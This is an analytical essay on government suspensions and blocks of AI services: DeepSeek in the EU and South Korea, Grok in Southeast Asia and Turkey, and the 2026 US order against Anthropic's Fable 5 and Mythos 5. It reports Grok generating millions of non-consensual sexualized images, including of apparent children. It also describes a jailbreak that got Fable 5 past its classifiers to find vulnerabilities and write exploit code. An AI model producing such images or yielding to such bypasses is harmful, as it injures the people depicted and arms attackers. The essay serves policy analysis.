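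The commissioner's main ground was Article 46 of the GDPR, on transfers outside the EU. The EU has not recognized China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so a company sending data there must provide its own safeguards. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) argued that DeepSeek had not shown that it provided them, that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no enforceable rights in China. A better privacy policy, like the one that satisfied South Korea, would not fix this. The commissioner also made a stronger case than the Garante had for applying the GDPR, because the app had a German store description and worked in German.

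Commissioner Kamp did not fine DeepSeek, because no one could enforce the penalty in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. Instead, on June 27, Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to the company hosting it, which must then review the report and decide what to do.

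The recipient of such a report may refuse to act on it, so it is not a suspension order. Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that both companies eventually refused. At the end of 2025, the commissioner planned to use the stores' internal complaint procedure and could then go to an outside dispute body, whose decisions would not bind the stores either.

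Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this route makes Apple and Google decide complicated GDPR disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it stays available in the next. The first objection seems right to me. A store's review team can recognize a counterfeit app, but deciding whether Chinese law gives users adequate remedies is for a regulator or a court. The refusal was also predictable, since the commissioner had not first obtained a binding decision the stores could cite.

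### What removal from an app store does

The three cases left different parts of the service available:

| | Italy | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| New downloads | Stopped before the order | Stopped for 72 days | Continued |
| Installed apps and website | Within the order, but open to registered users on the day of the order | Kept working | Outside the request |
| Copies of the model run by others | Outside the order | Outside the agreement | Outside the request |

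The app was removed from app stores in Italy and South Korea because DeepSeek agreed to it. DeepSeek refused in Germany, and the app stayed in stores there. Apple and Google could have removed it without DeepSeek's consent, but none of the regulators ordered them to. DeepSeek may have accepted removal in South Korea because removing an app is easy to do and to reverse.

Because removal stops only new downloads, its effect depends on how early it happens. In South Korea it happened 18 days after use peaked, when new installations had fallen by 88%. If installations had continued at 20,452 a day, the suspension would have prevented about 1.5 million. The true number is probably much lower, because interest was falling quickly and anyone who wanted DeepSeek could still use the website.

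The PIPC asked people who already had the app not to enter personal information into it, and promised to check how DeepSeek was handling their data. But the suspension did not protect these users, whose data had prompted the PIPC to act. DeepSeek kept sending users' prompts to Volcano until April 10, almost eight weeks into the suspension.

The suspension still kept new users away from a service with known faults and gave DeepSeek a reason to fix them. But the fix that helped existing users most, ending the transfers to Volcano, came from the inspection. A regulator worried about existing users could have asked DeepSeek in February to stop those transfers and left the app in the stores. It's unclear whether the company would have agreed as quickly without the suspension.

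### When users move to another host

The Italian order names the DeepSeek service and the two companies that run it, so it does not cover copies of the open-weight model that other companies run. Those companies must still follow the GDPR.

Whether switching to another host of the same model defeats the order depends on the harm the order was meant to prevent. A translator in Milan who has been pasting clients' letters into DeepSeek's app might move to a European company that hosts the model. If that company keeps the data in the EU, the letters no longer go to China. The Garante can also enforce an order against the company, and the translator can sue it. For a privacy order, this substitution is close to ideal, because it resolves most of the Garante's complaints about DeepSeek and the translator can still use the model. The order fails if the translator circumvents it by using DeepSeek's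 own website, which sends the letters to the same servers as before.

Few ordinary users are likely to make that move, however, because the full model needs server hardware. Someone who used a free app will probably look for another one. Switching may reduce the risk from the Chinese authorities but do little about other uses of the data. Researchers at IMDEA Networks tested nine chatbots, including DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that every one contacted at least one outside analytics or tracking service, according to MacTechNews' *Studie*. They counted 124 outside domains in total, belonging to 44 companies, though the chatbots differed considerably in how much they shared.

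Moving to another host also doesn't help people whose personal details were in the training data, many of whom may never have used DeepSeek. The Berlin commissioner's annual report says that removing a personal detail from a language model may require deleting or retraining the whole model and, if the developer has published it, deleting every copy. The report concludes that a person's objection has to take effect before training starts. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, an order comes too late to remove those details from every copy.

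A government worried about what the model does, for instance because tests have found its safeguards weak, could write a broader ban that also covers other hosts. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the ban included apps built on DeepSeek's AI, according to *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026). The government can do this as an employer because it controls which software its staff use. To extend such a ban to the public, a regulator would have to find every product that runs on the model, including those whose customers don't know they are using it.

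## Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualized images of real people, including children. All three restored access within about three weeks, after xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, gave assurances. Most of the victims were people whose photos someone else had uploaded or pointed Grok to, whereas the DeepSeek orders protected people from a service they had chosen to use.

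### The images

In December 2025 xAI enabled Grok to edit pictures on X. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's public account would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this kind of abuse used to require finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and then distributing it somewhere else, whereas on X it took one public reply.

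Requests for Grok images rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation.

To estimate how many were sexualized, the newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One identified images of women, the other classified those as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. This gave an estimate of at least 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualized, which scales up to about three million, according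 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, while the newspaper counted only women. CCDH also classed any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, which would include Musk's joke image of himself. Two other counts suggest that both estimates are about the right size. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate set of over 20,000 images. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate, Grok would produce about 1.4 million in nine days.

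The newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million is safer to quote because it was meant to be conservative. Neither large estimate measured consent, but in a later sample of 1,526 sexualized edits, Fontana and colleagues found only 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum, and CCDH judged whether the images appeared to show children, not whether each one was illegal. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still on X, according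 to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

### The three blocks

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent its first notice to X and xAI on January 3, demanding technical safeguards and better moderation. By that day, a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X replied to the MCMC on January 7, received a second notice on January 8 and replied again on January 9. According to World of Buzz, the MCMC complained that both replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. User reports can get an image taken down only after it has been public.

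Indonesia was the first to block Grok, on January 10. Alexander Sabar, who supervises the country's digital space, said Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes*. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day. Its block was to last until X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly against content involving women and children, Bernama reported. On January 13, Malaysia announced legal action against both companies, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026).

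In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) asked the telecom regulator on January 16 to block Grok within 24 hours, relying on the country's cybercrime law. DICT secretary Henry Aguda said the president had told officials to act first when the public was being harmed, according to the Philippine News Agency's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI* reported that the regulator met the deadline.

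Aguda said Grok could return if it complied with the country's "internet fair use policy", which gave xAI little idea of what to change. The news agency's report also wrongly listed Britain, the European Union and South Korea among the places that had banned Grok.

### What the blocks covered

The three governments announced blocks on Grok but not on X, and Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, later described its measure as a restriction on "the Grok application". The blocks therefore probably covered Grok's own app and website, but it is unclear whether they covered Grok inside X. Grok's replies there reach users as part of X's traffic, so the governments would need X's help to block only those replies.

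This gap matters because the millions of images in the estimates all came from Grok's public account on X. If the blocks missed that account, they cut off private use of Grok while the account that had caused the outcry stayed available.

Even a complete block would have only partly protected people. Someone in another country could still have edited a photo of a woman in Jakarta and posted the result on X, where her friends would see it. A complete block would have done more against abusers in the victim's own country, such as classmates, colleagues and former partners.

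There seems to be no public data on how many people in the three countries kept using Grok during the blocks. The largest dataset on Grok's public conversations, from Fontana and colleagues, begins on February 19, after all three blocks had ended.

In their data, only 2.5% of about two million public conversations with Grok included an image that Grok had made. Earlier research that they cite found that people mostly used Grok on X to look up information, check facts and argue. The share with images was probably higher in early January, before X restricted them, but a block aimed at image editing would still have cut off many people who never used that feature.

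### How access returned

The Philippines lifted its block on January 21, after five days. The country's cybercrime agency said xAI had promised that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that promise would end all image editing. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to remove deepfake and pornographic features for the Philippine market.

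According to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), the DICT said it had lifted the ban after several agencies carried out a technical assessment. But the cybercrime agency announced Grok's return before holding its formal meeting with xAI to settle the operational details.

Malaysia lifted its block in late January, after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the necessary safeguards in place. The MCMC based its decision on X's "clarifications and initial confirmations", according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. This seems a weaker standard than the one the MCMC set on January 11, when it said the block would stay until the safeguards were effective.

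Indonesia took the longest to restore access, starting on February 1 after 22 days. X had sent the communications ministry a written commitment to take steps to improve the service and prevent abuse. Sabar called the commitment "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", according to Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). A written commitment gives a regulator something to hold the company to, but the ministry would have to run its own tests of Grok to know whether X was keeping it.

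### Why xAI restricted Grok

The blocks came in the middle of a busy two weeks for X and xAI:

| January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Malaysia sends its first notice | |
| 5 | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X and sets a deadline of January 9 | |
| 8 | Malaysia sends its second notice | X limits image generation through Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
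| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | South Korea tells X to protect young people from harmful Grok content | X announces that Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 | The Philippines orders its block | |

The blocks cannot have caused the first restriction, because X introduced it two days before Indonesia blocked Grok. Malaysia's notices may have contributed, but so may Ofcom's deadline, which *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) describes as firm. The Philippine block also came too late to have caused the second restriction.

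The change on January 14 is harder to explain because it came three days after Malaysia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a site in Britain. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall raised both possibilities in Parliament and that the British government said it would criminalize "nudification apps". X had more to lose from a British block on the whole social network than from blocks on Grok alone.

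X also applied the new limit to everyone who used Grok's account. If it had only wanted to satisfy Indonesia and Malaysia, it could have turned off image editing there. It already planned to use geoblocking to prevent people from making such images where they are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's note *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. A worldwide change fits better with worldwide pressure, although a single rule may also have been easier to run.

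X was most likely responding to combined pressure from governments, victims and the press, and the first two blocks added to that pressure. The blocks played a larger part in the promises xAI and X made to the three governments. It is unclear whether those promises led to any changes beyond those X had announced on January 14, because no one seems to have published tests of Grok from those countries before and after the blocks.

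The blocks got a formal response quickly, while the investigations in Europe have been slow. On January 15, Ofcom welcomed X's changes but said its investigation would continue, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On February 3, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By October 14, it had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had still made no findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

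The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026 and had not announced an outcome by December. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned Grok. The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December, almost a year after the images appeared.

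South Korea acted quickly but did not suspend access. Its interim ruling required X to set up safety measures for young people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026).

### Tests of the new limits

X's restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that by January 22 Grok's account on X was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

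Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with a series of prompts and found that it still sometimes made sexualized images of people, even when told that the subjects did not consent. Reuters published the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), two days after Indonesia began restoring access. Grok was no longer producing full nudity, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*, which also relays that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. Those refusals suggest that effective safeguards were technically possible.

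The reporters' tests show what Grok would do when asked, but not how often people asked. Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public replies from February 19 to March 27 and found 50,041 conversations that contained a Grok image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received one. A researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the image conversations.

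The January estimates of 41% and 65% counted every sexualized image, while the later study's 3% counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for one of a real person, so the difference does not show that the restrictions reduced the problem. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say that they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. The better evidence of an improvement is that the total number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users, as Conger and colleagues reported.

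The study suggests that the safeguards were weaker against requests to remove clothes or add other sexualized outfits than against requests for swimwear. Only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved changing someone's clothes to swimwear, while 54.1% involved other or broader kinds of sexualized outfit, such as a bunny suit, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or exposing more skin. (One conversation could fall into several categories.) X may have mainly trained Grok to refuse requests for bikinis, but without earlier data this is only a guess.

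The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for 20.3% of the cases. If X's limit was working as announced, all 839 were paying subscribers, so X could have identified and suspended the worst offenders without taking Grok away from anyone else.

These figures are global and exclude private use of Grok, so they cannot show whether X kept its promises to Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. But they show that Grok's public account was still producing the kind of image that had led to the blocks, weeks after all three governments had accepted assurances from X and xAI.

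Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok for February and March but had not published the results by October. It did find that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) linked the news to new restrictions on Grok, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted its investigation. The episode shows that X would sometimes fix a specific fault without a block when a regulator pointed it out.

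### Turkey's order against particular posts

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara, Turkey, issued an order against some of Grok's posts after prosecutors said they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values.

The Turkish court order seems to have blocked only some of Grok's content, although some reports, including Digital Watch's *Grok AI chatbot suspended in Turkey following court order*, described it as a ban on the whole chatbot. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) says that the court blocked "some content", and Global Voices cites the Turkish cyber law expert Yaman Akdeniz, who put the number of blocked posts at about 50.

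A second Turkish order, in September 2025, was broader, covering Grok's whole account on X on grounds of national security and public order. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns* reported that X had not enforced the order by September 12 and that people in Turkey could still see the account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that the order did not cover the separate chatbot built into X. This supports the view that a government has trouble cutting off Grok inside X unless X cooperates.

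Blocking particular posts was possible in July because the prosecutors objected to a limited number of existing statements. It would not have worked against the images in January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that Grok was making 190 sexualized images a minute, faster than a court could have listed them. The Southeast Asian governments needed to stop new images from appearing, so they had to either block the service or get X to turn off image editing.

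## The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, and it withdrew both from all its customers that night. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter filter. Unlike the Southeast Asian governments, which had blocked Grok over existing images, US officials feared future cyberattacks, so much of the dispute was about how dangerous the models were.

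### One model, two levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use the model to find and patch software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

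The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, filters that divert risky requests to a weaker model. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For example, someone who asks for help with errors in an online shop's payment code probably works for the shop, but a thief might ask the same question to find weaknesses in the code. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, knowing that this would annoy programmers.

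A jailbreak can succeed without being dangerous if it only gets the model to do something inside the safety margin. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

### The executive order of June 2

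A week before the release, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold the government sets through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

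The framework did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5, because the agencies had until August 1 to design it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials still complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. The complaint is weak because the order placed no duty on developers. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the milder claim that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

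### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities in software that its safeguards should have stopped it from examining. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had brought it up on a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and that officials there suggested he speak to Bessent. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies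 also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

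The 90-minute deadline came by phone, hours before the legal order, and Anthropic let it pass. Only people on Anthropic's side have described the deadline, although officials agree that they asked the company to withdraw the models before issuing the order. The order itself allowed no time, and customers had no wind-down period.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly 19 days after it went offline.

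Restoring Mythos 5 to everyone who had lost it took longer. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. The government thus still had a say in who could use the model after the license requirement had ended.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before sending the models abroad or giving a foreign national access to them, even inside the United States. A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

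Geoblocking had been enough for OpenAI in Italy because the Italian order concerned people in one country. An internet connection roughly shows where someone is but not their citizenship, so it can't distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague. Many people also use a model through their employer's account or another company's product, where Anthropic may not know who they are. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, which made it risky to guess a user's citizenship.

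Given a few weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving customers whose staff it could check. The June 26 letter made such checks unnecessary because it approved whole organizations, including their foreign employees. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The government seems to have wanted the models withdrawn for everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realizing that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official is right, the rule about foreign nationals was a quick way to shut the models down for everyone. Export law gave the Commerce Department a power over foreign access that it could use the same day, while the department had no equally obvious power to tell an American company to stop serving Americans.

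### Deemed exports and the legal basis

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applied this concept to Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

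Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

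It is doubtful that either ground covers the use of a chatbot over the internet. Someone in Paris who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

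Another problem with the regulation on military intelligence is that it applies to particular countries, whereas the letter restricted Britons and Canadians as much as Russians.

One argument for the order is that access to a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which a foreign company sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument, that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they explain how to build a tool for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Loveless, an export lawyer, defends the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* on the broader ground that export controls have always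 covered intangible technology and software.

The case for controlling the models' weights is fairly strong, but the case for banning their use worldwide looks much weaker. Controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was still pending, so it ended the suspension without first having to defend its reading of the law in court.

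### The government's case

The argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. In April the company gave the first of them only to selected partners. It then offered the public Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and relied on safeguards to contain the danger. Amazon got past some of the safeguards within two days, which gave officials some reason to doubt the others. Officials could also reverse a suspension in a few weeks, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid.

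Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate its warning, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic's products went offline. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

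Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic began in April with 12 launch partners and added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Then it told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecom company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecom company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

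These worries help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A method of bypassing Fable's safeguards has little bearing on Mythos 5, which lacks most of them and is available only to selected partners. The partial restoration of June 26 fits this explanation, since it allowed Mythos 5 only for organizations on a government-approved list.

The claim that the government suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos is more alarming but has less support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes it to one unnamed person. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

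Officials also wanted time to strengthen the government's own systems. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked until that was done, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The executive order had given agencies until July 2 to prioritize that work, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. If this was a real aim, a short suspension could have helped even without any change to the model. But accounts of the negotiations are about Anthropic's safeguards, and it is unclear how much government security improved in under three weeks.

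At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, denied that the order was a reaction to a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the government had acted on its own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. That assessment must have been quick, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, did not have to approve the letter.

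### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its June 12 statement, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

The company published more detailed tests on June 30. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code showing how to exploit the one flaw.

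Anthropic ran these tests itself and was losing money because of the claim it was testing, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own systems ask. However, Anthropic's June 30 account said that Fable 5 had also produced exploit code in one case, which its first statement had not mentioned. This makes the bypass look a little more serious than customers would have thought on June 12.

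Anthropic also objected to the standard the government was applying. It said testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, and probably no one can eliminate them. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. An administration official partly answered this argument, telling Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

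Anthropic and US officials were partly assessing different risks. Anthropic judged the technique by what Amazon had got out of it, which was help that many other models could give. Officials seem to have been more concerned about what a more determined user might get from it on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter. The tests of weaker models do not show what would happen in that case. However, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak, but officials could not have been sure of that within a day.

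### The security leaders' letter and other criticism

Two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the request by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Stamos, Abdine, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026), in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, accept that the Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but say they are not uniquely good at it. They do not regard checking whether code is secure as an offensive ability, because any model must do it to write secure code. They also argue that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and that withdrawing the best tools from defenders is dangerous when adversaries are catching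 up. If the government regulates models, they want it to rely on scientific evaluations, make its rules through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

The letter's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If many other models are about as good, defenders could have switched and lost little. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were much better, a way around Fable's safeguards would have been more useful to attackers. Both claims can hold only if the Amazon technique gave access to abilities that many models share, but not to the best abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even then, the loss to defenders came mainly from Mythos 5, because Fable 5 already blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, people in the field joked about it.

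Some officials responded to critics with a political complaint that did not address whether the technique was dangerous. Axios reported that the administration resented Anthropic for enlisting a security expert it regarded as a "radical Democrat".

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear. A ban on all foreign use could be justified as a precaution only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disputed whether they were. Rozenshtein also points out that controlling the weights could bar some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem, because many are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress decide when the government may switch off a model, with clear standards and a defined process.

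In an essay that same month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic was therefore objecting to how the government had used such a power, not to the government having one. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

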